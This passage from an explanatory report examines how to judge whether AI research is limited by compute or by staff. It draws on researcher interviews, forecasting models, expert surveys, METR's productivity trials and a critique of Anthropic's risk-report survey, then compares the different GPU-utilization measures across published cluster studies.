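The upper end of the range comes from one person, and nobody else gave an estimate above 10 times. Researcher 1's estimate for the first three years, 1.5 times, is below the lower end.

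The participants also disagreed about whether the speedup would last. Researcher 4 expected the first three years of progress to take under four months, but the next seven years' worth to take about three years, which is only two or three times the normal pace. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow over time. One participant thought the company would use up the readily available improvements and then face diminishing returns without more compute, but another expected a new paradigm within 3 to 10 years, comparable to the invention of the transformer (the design behind today's language models), which would make exploratory work more valuable. The scenario also gets harder over time, because to make ten years of progress in two, the AI workers have to make up for eight missing years of growth in compute.

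The participants' overall range of 2 to 20 times converts to an elasticity of 0.10 to 0.44. This counts 30 copies at 30 times the speed as 900 workers, though faster workers are not equivalent to more workers. One participant pointed out that extra researchers might create work for each other, such as code review. If the extra copies added nothing, labor would increase 30 times instead of 900, and the same answers would give twice the elasticity, 0.20 to 0.88.

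These answers also can't rank labor against compute, because nobody asked the participants what they could do with 30 times more compute and the same colleagues. A low elasticity of labor over such a huge range shows that something else would eventually become a constraint, which the participants said was compute. It doesn't show which of the two was worth more in March 2024.

### The disagreement over small experiments

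If compute is the limit, researchers can get around it by running smaller experiments, as they already routinely do. Participants noted that coding time usually limits small experiments more than GPUs do, so abundant labor would make many more of them possible.

Forethought asked researchers how much faster the experimental part of a project would go if the company ran experiments at small scale wherever possible, and their answers varied widely. Researcher 1 said 5 percent, researcher 5 said 15 to 20 percent, and researcher 3 said ten times. Researcher 4 gave no number but expected a massive speedup. Researcher 2 ranked small-scale experiments above eliminating all bugs, which they had estimated would give a speedup of 1.5 to 2 times.

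The main question is whether small experiments can predict what happens in large models. One participant said that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. But researchers first found the transformer with experiments that were tiny by current standards. An improvement also doesn't have to work equally well at both scales, as long as careful measurements at several small sizes show that the benefit is growing. How often small experiments are enough probably varies between areas of research, so an interviewer should ask about the respondent's own area and, ideally, for an example of a result that changed when the team scaled it up.

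The researchers disagreed even more about allocation. Researcher 3 thought, with great uncertainty, that moving GPUs and people to the right projects might speed up an entire project by 10 to 100 times, while researcher 4 thought allocation didn't matter very much. They may have worked at companies that were run differently, or they may have imagined different things.

Asking for both an overall speedup and its parts lets the interviewer check the answers against each other. Researcher 5 gave four gains that multiply to only 1.4 or 1.5, but expected three years of progress in one. The answers are compatible if experiments now take up about half of the elapsed time. Labor could then eliminate the other half, which would double the pace, and finishing experiments 1.45 times as fast would bring the total speedup to 2.9. Researcher 1 gave four gains that multiply to almost 1.9, more than the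 1.5 the researcher gave for a whole project, so some of the gains probably overlap.

There were only five participants, all from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress. They were also describing a company where AI agents did not yet do much of the research.

### Newer questions from forecasters

Forecasters have since asked similar questions more precisely. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, define a progress multiplier as the number of weeks of research without AI help that would produce as much progress as one week with it. They count only progress in algorithms and hold compute roughly fixed, whereas Forethought counted all progress in capabilities while compute kept growing. This difference alone can make the numbers differ. For example, if half of all progress came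 from larger training runs, which extra labor cannot speed up, then ten times faster progress in algorithms would make overall progress only 5.5 times faster.

Their forecast puts the multiplier at 5 for AI systems that match the best human coders, and at 25 for systems that match the best human researchers at everything. In both cases, the company has 30 AI workers for each human researcher, and they finish tasks 30 times faster. The figure of 25 comes mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical scenarios. If we treat the AI workers as a 900-fold increase in labor, the two figures give elasticities of 0.24 and 0.47. The second is slightly above the highest estimate in the interviews, but part of the gain comes from better researchers rather than more of them, because the AI workers all match the best human instead of being copies of the existing staff.

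Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that AI systems matching the best coders would make coding about 100 times faster, but that researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. They estimate that research overall would be 5 times faster, adding up several gains that include more flexible prioritization among projects. Removing coding alone would produce that speedup only if coding took 80 percent of the time. They later added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), the next model from their forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, puts the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier forecast did, largely because the group expects smaller speedups before that point.

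METR (2025), which tests the abilities of AI models, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. One question was how likely AI progress is to become more than three times faster if AI matches top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Asking for a probability shows how unsure people are, which a single multiplier doesn't show. But the question doesn't specify how much additional labor there would be, so nobody can convert the answers into an elasticity.

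### Unlimited compute and halved inputs

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey of people who attended three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. Of the 164 people who completed it, 51.2 percent expected the rate of AI progress to at least double if all researchers had unlimited computational resources.

The word "unlimited" makes the question vivid but hard to use, because without a multiplier the formula from the first section gives no elasticity. A speedup of exactly two would match an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 with equal weights on compute and labor, but many respondents expected a larger speedup. The same page of the survey showed a chart of training compute doubling every 3.5 months, which may have prompted respondents to think about compute. Gelles and colleagues point out that the survey had no comparable question about data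 or talent.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked about having less of several inputs in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and repeated the questions in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Authors from two leading machine learning conferences estimated how much less progress in AI capabilities there would have been over the past decade with less of a given input. In 2016, between 59 and 71 people answered each question.

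| Change over the past decade | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 | Implied elasticity, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 25% | 0.42 |
| Hardware costs fell 5-fold instead of 20-fold | 50% | 60% | at least 0.66 |
| Half as much effort on training datasets | 40% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% | not an input |

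The elasticities come from the same formula, with the remaining fraction of progress replacing the speedup. For example, if halving the number of researchers reduces progress by 25 percent, the elasticity is ln 0.75 / ln 0.5 = 0.42.

Hardware had the highest median in 2022, but its question described a larger change than the others. Computing would have cost four times as much as it really did by the end of the decade. The difference was smaller in earlier years, so 0.66 is a minimum, and the table can't show whether hardware or datasets mattered more. The sample answers in the 2016 wording, 50 percent for researchers and 75 percent for hardware, may also have influenced people. Progress in algorithms is part of what researchers, compute and data produce, not a resource.

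Cheaper hardware over a decade allowed both larger final training runs and more experiments, and the question doesn't separate the two. So a lab could owe most of its progress to cheaper chips and still have more chips for experiments than its researchers could use.

In the third survey, in 2023, participants again thought that cheaper computing had mattered most, and put researcher effort and algorithms last (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The differences were modest, which Grace and colleagues read as evidence against the common story that cheap computing dominates AI progress. Answers varied widely for every input. The researchers also found many more answers of 0 and 100 percent than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Taken literally, an answer of 100 percent for researcher effort means that with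 half the researchers the field would have made no progress in ten years.

### Ten times more or ten times less

Asking about less of an input gives different information than asking about more. The three-resource organization from the first section now completes 80 experiments a month. The table shows how many it would complete if one input changed and the other two stayed the same.

| Change in one input | GPU-hours | Researcher-hours | Reviewer-hours |
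|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| 10 percent more | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| 10 percent less | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Ten times less | 10 | 8 | 9 |

If an interviewer asks about ten times less, all three inputs look about equally essential, with elasticities between 0.90 and 1. That is true but doesn't help anyone decide what to buy. If the interviewer asks about ten times more, researcher-hours have the highest elasticity, but it is only 0.05 because reviewers run out of time almost at once. Only the two questions about 10 percent give the right elasticities, 1 for researcher-hours and 0 for the rest.

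Asking about both a tenfold increase and a tenfold cut can still be a useful check. Suppose someone thinks the company would move ten times more slowly with a tenth of the staff, but hardly any faster with ten times the staff. This implies that the company has almost exactly as many people as it can use. That may be right, since a well-run company tries to buy its inputs in the proportions it needs. But it would be a coincidence at a company whose compute has been growing much faster than its staff, and the interviewer should ask for the reason.

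A question about 10 percent less is also easier to answer, because respondents can look at what is running now and say what they would stop, without imagining new projects.

### Trading a hire against money

Another kind of counterfactual question is about a trade, such as "How much extra funding would you accept in place of your next hire?" When the three-resource organization can also run cruder experiments, it can add one experiment a month with either 30 more researcher-hours or 3,000 more GPU-hours. A half-time researcher, who works 80 hours and costs $12,000 a month, would add about 2.7 experiments. Getting the same number with GPUs would take 8,000 GPU-hours, or $24,000 a month. A manager who understood this would refuse any offer below $24,000. The gap between that figure and the researcher's $12,000 cost shows that the organization is short of people it can hire, not money.

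If the organization could use only the original method, extra GPUs would add nothing. If it also couldn't find anyone else to hire, no amount of money would match the value of the hire. A very large answer can therefore mean either that the hire is very valuable or that money is nearly useless, so the interviewer should ask what the money would buy.

Two details of the wording change the answer. The manager needs to know whether the hire's salary comes on top of the money offered, a difference of $12,000 a month in this example. Asking about losing a current employee also differs from asking about gaining a new one, because the current employee knows the code and the new one will need a senior colleague's time. Interviewers should also ask separately about junior and senior hires. An AI safety organization with funding and many junior applicants but no one to supervise them, like those that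 MATS Research described, might give up a great deal for one more senior researcher and nothing for another junior.

Inside an AI company, it may be easier to ask about this tradeoff in GPU-hours than in money, since team leads often know their quotas better than their budgets. A team lead's answer to "How much of your allocation would you give up for one more researcher?" directly shows the marginal value they place on compute relative to staff.

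### A short questionnaire

The questions below cover four inputs. Each changes one input for the next three months and leaves the others as they are.

| Input | Question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | You can use ten times as many GPU-hours. Which experiments do you start, in what order, and how large is each? | When does the list run out, and who would run the experiments? |
| Staff | Your team has ten times as many people, as good as the present ones. What do the new people do in the first month? | What would they be waiting for by the second? |
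| Review | Someone qualified answers every request for review within an hour. Which of your last five projects would have finished sooner, and by how much? | What would have held them up instead? |
| Data | You can have any dataset, set of tasks or grading scheme you like. Which one do you choose, and what do you do with it? | Could you have made it yourselves with more people or more compute? |

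A tenfold increase in review or data is hard to picture, so the questions about them describe something concrete. The follow-up about data matters because some data shortages come from a shortage of the people or compute needed to produce the data.

After each row, the interviewer asks three more questions:

1. How many months of normal progress would you make in these three months? Give a low, a middle and a high figure.
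2. If you had only 10 percent more of this input, what is the one thing you would add?
3. If you had 10 percent less, what would you drop first, and who would notice?

The figures from the first question go into the formula, but the answers to the other two matter more for deciding what to buy. If a team would respond to a 10 percent cut in compute by stopping a run whose result nobody needs, but to a 10 percent cut in staff time by delaying its main project, it is short of people, whatever multiplier it gave for ten times more GPUs. If it would use 10 percent more compute to start a new run and can say what the run is for, more compute has some value too, and the trade question can help compare it with more staff time.

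Now that agents do so much of the work, an interviewer who asks about ten times more staff should say whether the new workers are people or agents and, if they are agents, whose chips they run on. In the 2024 interviews, the extra AI workers came with their own compute. A team lead today may instead imagine agents that run on the team's own GPUs, in which case the question changes both labor and compute.

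## How far can researchers' own answers be trusted?

A team lead's guess about what the team would do with ten times more compute is hard to check, because the team never gets it. Guesses about AI tools are easier to check, since a programmer can do some tasks with the tools and others without them. METR made this comparison in 2025 and found that the programmers misjudged how much the tools helped, even after finishing the tasks.

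### Developers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomized trial of 16 developers, who were paid $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects. They had contributed to these projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real bugs and feature requests and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on that task. Because the tasks were listed in advance, developers could not appear more productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

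The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The last column of the table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time per task | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | 39% less | 61 minutes |
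| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the true slowdown could be slight. But even the lower end is 22 percentage points from what the developers believed.

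The developers went wrong when they compared their work with what it would have been without AI, not simply because they had a poor sense of time. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they knew fairly well which tasks would be long. The actual times were also their own reports, noted after each task, and these were accurate enough for the slowdown to show up.

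Respondents have to make the same kind of comparison to answer questions about compute or staff, and they are usually in a worse position to make it. Each developer in the trial had done about eight tasks with AI and seven without, but someone who has always worked with four GPUs has no experience of working with more or fewer.

The slowdown itself is weak evidence about AI tools today, because the projects were old and averaged over a million lines of code, the developers knew them unusually well, and the models are long out of date. The gap between what the developers believed and what was measured matters more here, though it comes from only 16 people.

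### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thinks AI was probably speeding people up by then, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much.

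The trial ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse. People who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

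The missing tasks were mostly those where developers expected AI to help a lot, so the measured speedups are probably too small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) re-analyzes the data and tries to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20 percent, compared with an unadjusted 6 percent for the whole sample, but its author deliberately chose assumptions that favor a large speedup.

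METR is now considering shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, trials that give everyone the same fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. It also plans to use records of how people work and more careful questionnaires. A trial of compute could fail for the same reason. If an organization asked for volunteers to give up half their GPUs for a month, the teams that most needed them would decline.

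### Speed and value

METR had meanwhile gone back to surveys and tried to ask better questions. Between February and April 2026, it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people produced because of AI).

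The increase in researchers' speed from AI can differ a lot from the increase in the value of their work, because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report being 3.9 times as fast. But if the website hardly matters to the project, the researcher would never have built it by hand, and the value of the week's work has barely changed.

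In METR's survey, the median answer for speed was 3 times. METR worded the question about value in three ways, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Under one of these wordings, respondents also estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 was in the middle of METR's first trial, when developers believed they had gained about that much but measurements showed a loss. The trial involved different people doing different work, so it doesn't prove that the survey respondents misremembered.

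METR gives several reasons to doubt that the gains are as large as people reported:

- METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. They may have corrected for the known gap between belief and measurement, but they may also have corrected too much or have had different work.
- Seven people reported a gain of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It was suspicious of two more, and thought that a fifth had gained speed or quantity instead of value. It knew too little about the other two to judge.
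- Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but didn't.
- Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to finish.

METR nevertheless considers averages this high plausible. Surveys are cheap, and a company can run them on models that outsiders cannot test.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

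In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The report's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* treats the sample size as a minor objection and the answer options as a more serious problem.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which covered every chance below 50 percent. The result would have been the same whether all 16 employees had thought the chance was 45 percent or 1 percent.

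The survey's wording may also have pushed people toward low answers. The title named the safety threshold, the introduction said Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached it, and the table with the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

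Anthropic said that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question and "was clearly answering something different". METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct this. METR saw no reason, from summaries of the follow-up conversations, to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without reports of automated research.

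METR recommended using neutral wording, surveying more participants, and either adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting participants enter any percentage. The same advice applies to a survey about resources. If managers send out a "GPU shortage survey" whose mildest answer is "sometimes short", and then call only the teams that left the question blank, they will find a shortage even if none exists.

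### Mistakes that hide the constraint

People mostly notice the delays that affect them personally. Suppose 40 researchers each wait an hour a day for GPUs and write code in the meantime. One engineer, who has to approve every new dataset, is two weeks behind, and the next big project cannot start without the data. In a survey, 40 people would say they are short of GPUs and one would say they are short of time. The engineer would report no waiting, because there is always another dataset to approve. Counting complaints therefore favors whichever resource the most people share and can miss a single person who is the constraint.

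Researchers may also exaggerate what they need. If managers use interviews to decide who gets chips, a team gains by saying it needs more, and usually loses nothing if it turns out to be wrong. Few team leads will volunteer that they have more people than they can use, since they might lose some. Promising that answers won't affect quotas would help with exaggeration, but not with honest mistakes. In METR's trial, the developers had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and METR offered the outside experts up to $50 or $100 for accurate forecasts, yet both groups were far off.

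A shortage of research judgment is especially hard for a team to see in itself, because it looks like a shortage of something else. Suppose a team has enough GPUs to run ten experiments a month, and two turn out to be useful. If the team chose its experiments better, four might be useful. Twice as many GPUs would also produce four useful experiments, and the team will probably ask for those GPUs because it can see ten more experiments waiting to run. It lacks the judgment to notice that most of the waiting experiments aren't worth running. An outsider who reads the team's last 20 results has a better chance of noticing.

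Finally, people who speed up one task tend to overestimate the effect on the whole. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic employees who voted in informal polls in October 2026 said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The figures measure different things from different starting points, so both could be right.

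Anthropic had earlier reported a fourfold gain in productivity from its model Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that this could mean several things. AI might be as useful as having every employee work four times as fast, or as having four times as many employees, which would help less. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, the measure of speed that METR warns about.

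Even on the first meaning, Redwood Research estimates that progress would be only about 1.75 times as fast. It assumes a constant elasticity of 0.55 for labor speed, with the compute for experiments unchanged, so making labor four times as fast makes progress in algorithms 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. It also assumes that a third of all AI progress comes from larger training runs, which don't speed up, so the total is about two thirds of 2.15 plus one third. Redwood Research also finds elasticities of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would give totals of about 1.3 and 2.1. It doubted the fourfold figure as well. Its own low-confidence guess was 1.55, which by the same formula would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

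Something similar may happen after the code is written. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) cites a report by the software company CircleCI, which found that developers were writing code faster while less of it reached production.

### Naming a constraint and sizing it

The developers in the 2025 trial were better at explaining what got in their way than at estimating the overall effect. They said that knowing a project well made it hard for AI to help them, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they were more familiar with. Most said they had to make major changes to the AI's code, and screen recordings showed that they spent 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up AI output. Some said that waiting for the AI to respond was important, but it took only 4 percent of their time in the recordings.

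So self-reports are better at identifying possible constraints than at measuring them. In the CSET survey, researchers wanted to spend extra money on people before compute. That is a good reason to look for a shortage of people, but it can't show how much another hire would add. The developers' forecasts suggest that people may rank things correctly even when they misjudge the sizes, but no one seems to have tested whether this holds when they rank resources.

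Asking for the same quantity in several ways helps an interviewer find answers that people haven't thought through. Comparing answers about different inputs can help too. Suppose a team lead says that 10 percent more compute would raise output by 8 percent, 10 percent more staff by 7 percent, and 10 percent more review time by 6 percent. If these are the team's only inputs, each has diminishing returns, and doubling all three would at most double output, then the three gains can't add up to more than 10 percent. The lead's add up to 21 percent, so at least one is too high, and probably all of them are, though compute may still be the input that would raise output most.

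Forecasts are more useful if someone checks them later. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they report at the time, but this would only compare one self-report with another. An organization can do better by checking forecasts against the experiments a team completes. When a team gets more GPUs, its lead can write down which extra experiments it will run in the next three months, and a manager can then count how many of them it ran. If the lead expected ten and the team ran four, the manager knows to discount the lead's next forecast.

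Real consequences can also make people answer more carefully. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29 percent of salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considered this weak evidence and suggested repeating the question with some chance of taking the tools away. A manager could similarly carry out some of the trades between GPU-hours and hires that team leads say they would accept.

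It also matters who answers. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, since they have to decide whether AI tools are worth the money. Redwood Research would prefer employees who understand exactly what the question means, even if they aren't representative. In the trial, the economists were further off than the developers, so distance from the work doesn't guarantee accuracy. But if researchers and cluster engineers separately name the same shortage, that is better evidence than 40 researchers naming it.

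Even people in the same role may name different causes. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the company's faster progress. Records of past projects could help to separate these explanations by showing whether the number of experiments per researcher or the number of researchers grew more.

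Estimates based on records can also be wrong. METR (2026) had a language model read transcripts of its staff's sessions with coding agents and estimate how long a person would have needed for the work. These estimates were on average within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, but the human estimates were guesses too. Kwa (2026) concluded from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code that coding agents alone must have at least doubled its researchers' effective output. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

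Records are the safest source for the parts of an answer that concern the past. If a researcher says a project lost two weeks to the GPU queue but the job log shows three days, the interviewer can ask what happened during the other eleven days.

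## What does accelerator utilization show?

The software that runs a computing cluster records which jobs had which chips, and for how long, so the data don't depend on anyone's memory. People usually reduce these records to one percentage, utilization. A manager can be wrong to conclude from 95 percent utilization that the organization needs more chips, or from 30 percent that it has too many, partly because people use the word for several different measures. The same cluster can score 90 percent on one of them and 20 percent on another.

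### Six measures, often with one name

| Measure | What it counts | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | The chips an organization owns or rents | Purchase and rental records |
| In service | Share of installed chips that are working and open to jobs | Repair and health monitoring |
| Allocated | Share of chips assigned to a job, used or not | The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines |
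| Running code | Share of time with at least one program running on the chip | Nvidia's `nvidia-smi` command |
| Arithmetic units busy | Average share of the chip's arithmetic units that have work | Nvidia's data center monitoring software, DCGM |
| Share of peak speed | Arithmetic done, relative to the chip's maximum | A calculation from the program's arithmetic and its running time |

Suppose a researcher reserves one GPU for ten hours. A program runs on it for eight of those hours, and during that time half of the arithmetic units have work on average. The busy units run at half their top speed because they often wait for data from memory. Over the ten hours, the GPU is 100 percent allocated, runs code 80 percent of the time, has 40 percent of its arithmetic units busy on average, and reaches 20 percent of its peak speed. If a tenth of the cluster's chips are out of service and jobs like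 this one hold 70 percent of the rest, the installed chips together reach 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 13 percent, of their peak.

The measure of running code is the easiest to get and the most misleading. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) tested it by running an empty loop on varying numbers of the 108 arithmetic units in an Nvidia A100. A job that uses just one unit can show up as 100 percent utilization. DCGM's counter avoids this by averaging over all the units, but it still counts a unit as active while the unit waits for memory (Cankur, Austin and colleagues, *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*).

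The share of peak speed is the strictest measure, and no real program gets close to 100 percent. Suppose a chip can do 1,000 trillion operations a second and read 4 trillion bytes a second from its memory. A program that does 100 operations on each byte can do at most 400 trillion operations a second, which is 40 percent of peak. It would need to do 250 operations on each byte to reach peak. Using this kind of calculation, Cankur and colleagues found that memory speed limited 81 percent of the jobs they studied. Those jobs would gain little from a chip with faster arithmetic and the same memory.

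For training runs, engineers call this measure model FLOPs utilization. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) puts it at 35 to 45 percent for well-optimized models, and estimates that training servers are operational only 80 percent of the time on average. Together, these figures imply that even good training code gets 28 to 36 percent of the chips' theoretical output. The Information, a technology news site, reported that Elon Musk's xAI reached about 11 percent on roughly 500,000 GPUs, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to exceed 40 percent.

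A training run at 40 percent of peak speed is performing well, and the other 60 percent is not spare capacity that a manager could reassign. A utilization figure also depends on whether it covers only the chips in a run or the whole fleet, since chips between runs count as zero in a fleet-wide figure. According to *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026), published estimates of GPU utilization range from 5 to 50 percent. Some of that spread probably comes from differences in what people measured.

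### A worked example from Boston

Boston University (2026) publishes quarterly figures for a GPU cluster that 77 of its researchers used between July and September 2026. They reserved 49,437 GPU-hours, which was 60 percent of capacity, so capacity was about 82,400 GPU-hours. They used 26,601 of those reserved hours, or 54 percent, which was about 32 percent of capacity (0.60 × 0.54).

The remaining 68 percent of capacity consists of 40 percent that nobody reserved and 28 percent that researchers reserved but didn't use. A manager who looked only at reservations would think the cluster was fairly busy and would miss the 28 percent.

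Even 32 percent may overstate use. The dashboard doesn't define "utilized", and if it means that some code was running, the share of arithmetic units at work was probably lower. But the figures don't prove that the university has too many GPUs. The pool has five kinds, from the V100 with 16 GB of memory to the H200 with 144 GB. If most of the unreserved hours were on V100s, a researcher who needed an H200 could still have been short of compute. A quarterly average can also hide a week before a deadline when people wanted every chip.

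### What cluster studies have measured

The largest of these studies, *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), analyzed six months of 2025 records from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. The records cover 155,410 GPUs and jobs from 81 departments. They include training, development and serving (running models for users), but not the pretraining of Alibaba's largest models. High-priority jobs held 68 percent of the GPUs on average, and high- and low-priority jobs together held 93 percent. But in serving jobs, the largest category of work, a median of only 6 percent of the GPUs' arithmetic units were busy.

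Two studies of Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used mostly for scientific computing, show how much the choice of summary statistic matters. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), a conference paper from Boston University and the laboratory, examined 118,276 jobs from July 2024. It found that 63 percent of them reached at least 75 percent GPU utilization at some point, and concluded that most jobs use the GPUs efficiently.

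But a job that is busy for ten seconds in an hour can also reach 75 percent. Cankur and colleagues instead averaged utilization over each job's whole running time, for 75,703 jobs from March 2025. The median was 38 percent for jobs on a single four-GPU machine, and the mean was at most about 48 percent for every job size. These figures give the share of time that GPUs were running code, which is the loosest measure of use, and they exclude jobs that averaged below 1 percent.

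Cankur and colleagues also found that 12 percent of four-GPU jobs never used three of their GPUs. Perlmutter assigns whole machines, so someone who needs one GPU gets four, and all four count as allocated.

Average utilization also depends on whether it is weighted by jobs or by hours. In Sencan's data, 14 percent of jobs never used their GPUs but took up only 3 percent of the machine time. Someone deciding whether to buy chips should weight by GPU-hours, because a thousand tiny idle jobs may occupy less of the cluster than one long training run.

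The cluster most like a research laboratory's is CloudBrain-I, at Peng Cheng Laboratory in China. In *Tear Up the Bubble Boom*, Yang, Ye and colleagues traced about 155,000 jobs there over 328 days in 2020 and 2021. Its 520 users, mostly students and researchers, shared about 1,100 GPUs. Occupancy looked high, but the average job used only 21 percent of its GPUs' capacity, and 24 percent of jobs never used at least one of their GPUs. Research jobs include a lot of testing and debugging, during which users hold GPUs while they read error messages.

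Earlier studies reported similar findings. Microsoft's Philly trace, which covered 2,490 GPUs over three months in 2017, was among the first to report that a large shared cluster was far from fully used. The study attributed this mostly to slow networks and the need to start all of a job's GPUs together. The Helios study, published in 2021, also reported low utilization and long waits in several clusters run by the Chinese company SenseTime. Its trace covered 6,416 GPUs over six months of 2020. Both traces predate today's large language models, so they are weak evidence about a current AI company.

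| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudBrain-I | 328 days, 2020–21 | 1,100 | GPU utilization, average over jobs | 21% |
| Perlmutter | July 2024 | 6,144 | Highest utilization each job reached, average over jobs | 72% |
| Princeton University | 10 days, fall 2024 | 319 | Arithmetic units busy, whole cluster | 29% |
| Perlmutter | March 2025 | 7,168 | Running code, median of one-machine jobs | 38% |
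| Alibaba | 6 months, 2025 | 155,410 | Allocated, high-priority jobs only | 68% |
| Alibaba | 6 months, 2025 | 155,410 | Allocated, all jobs | 93% |
| Alibaba | 6 months, 2025 | 155,410 | Arithmetic units busy, median for serving users | 6% |

The results run from 6 to 93 percent, and both extremes come from the same cluster in the same six months.

### Why a full cluster may not need more chips

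Alibaba's increase from 68 to 93 percent is an example of filling spare capacity. Departments reserve more GPUs than they usually need, in case of busy hours or failures. Alibaba pays them a rebate for lending out the idle ones, which low-priority jobs can use at a discount. Most of these jobs are batch work, such as evaluating models or generating data. When a department wants its GPUs back, the scheduler evicts the low-priority job in 13 seconds on average.

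The high-priority work was the same at 68 percent utilization as at 93 percent. The additional jobs had some value, since departments paid for them, but probably less per GPU-hour than the work that could evict them. Utilization of 93 percent did not mean that important projects were short of chips, because those projects could take chips back from other jobs within a minute.

The three-resource organization from the first section runs 80 experiments a month, using 80,000 of its 100,000 GPU-hours. Researchers' time limits it to that number. Suppose someone writes a script that repeats every finished experiment with different random starting values until no GPU is free. Allocation rises from 80 to 100 percent, but the organization still completes only 80 different experiments. If it then lost 20,000 GPU-hours, it would lose only the repeats. AI agents make it easier to fill a cluster this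 way, because they can propose and start experiments all night without using researchers' time.

Inefficient code also makes chips look busy. If an engineer could cut a job from 200 GPU-hours to 100 by spending a day fixing a mistake, the organization may be short of engineering time rather than chips, but the utilization percentage would look the same either way.

Utilization becomes even less informative once managers reward it. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a brief online summary of The Information's reporting, mentions that some teams reportedly reran finished tests to improve their usage figures. The claim is second-hand and hard to confirm, but any team that loses GPUs when its usage looks low has a reason to do the same.

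### Why idle chips may be no use

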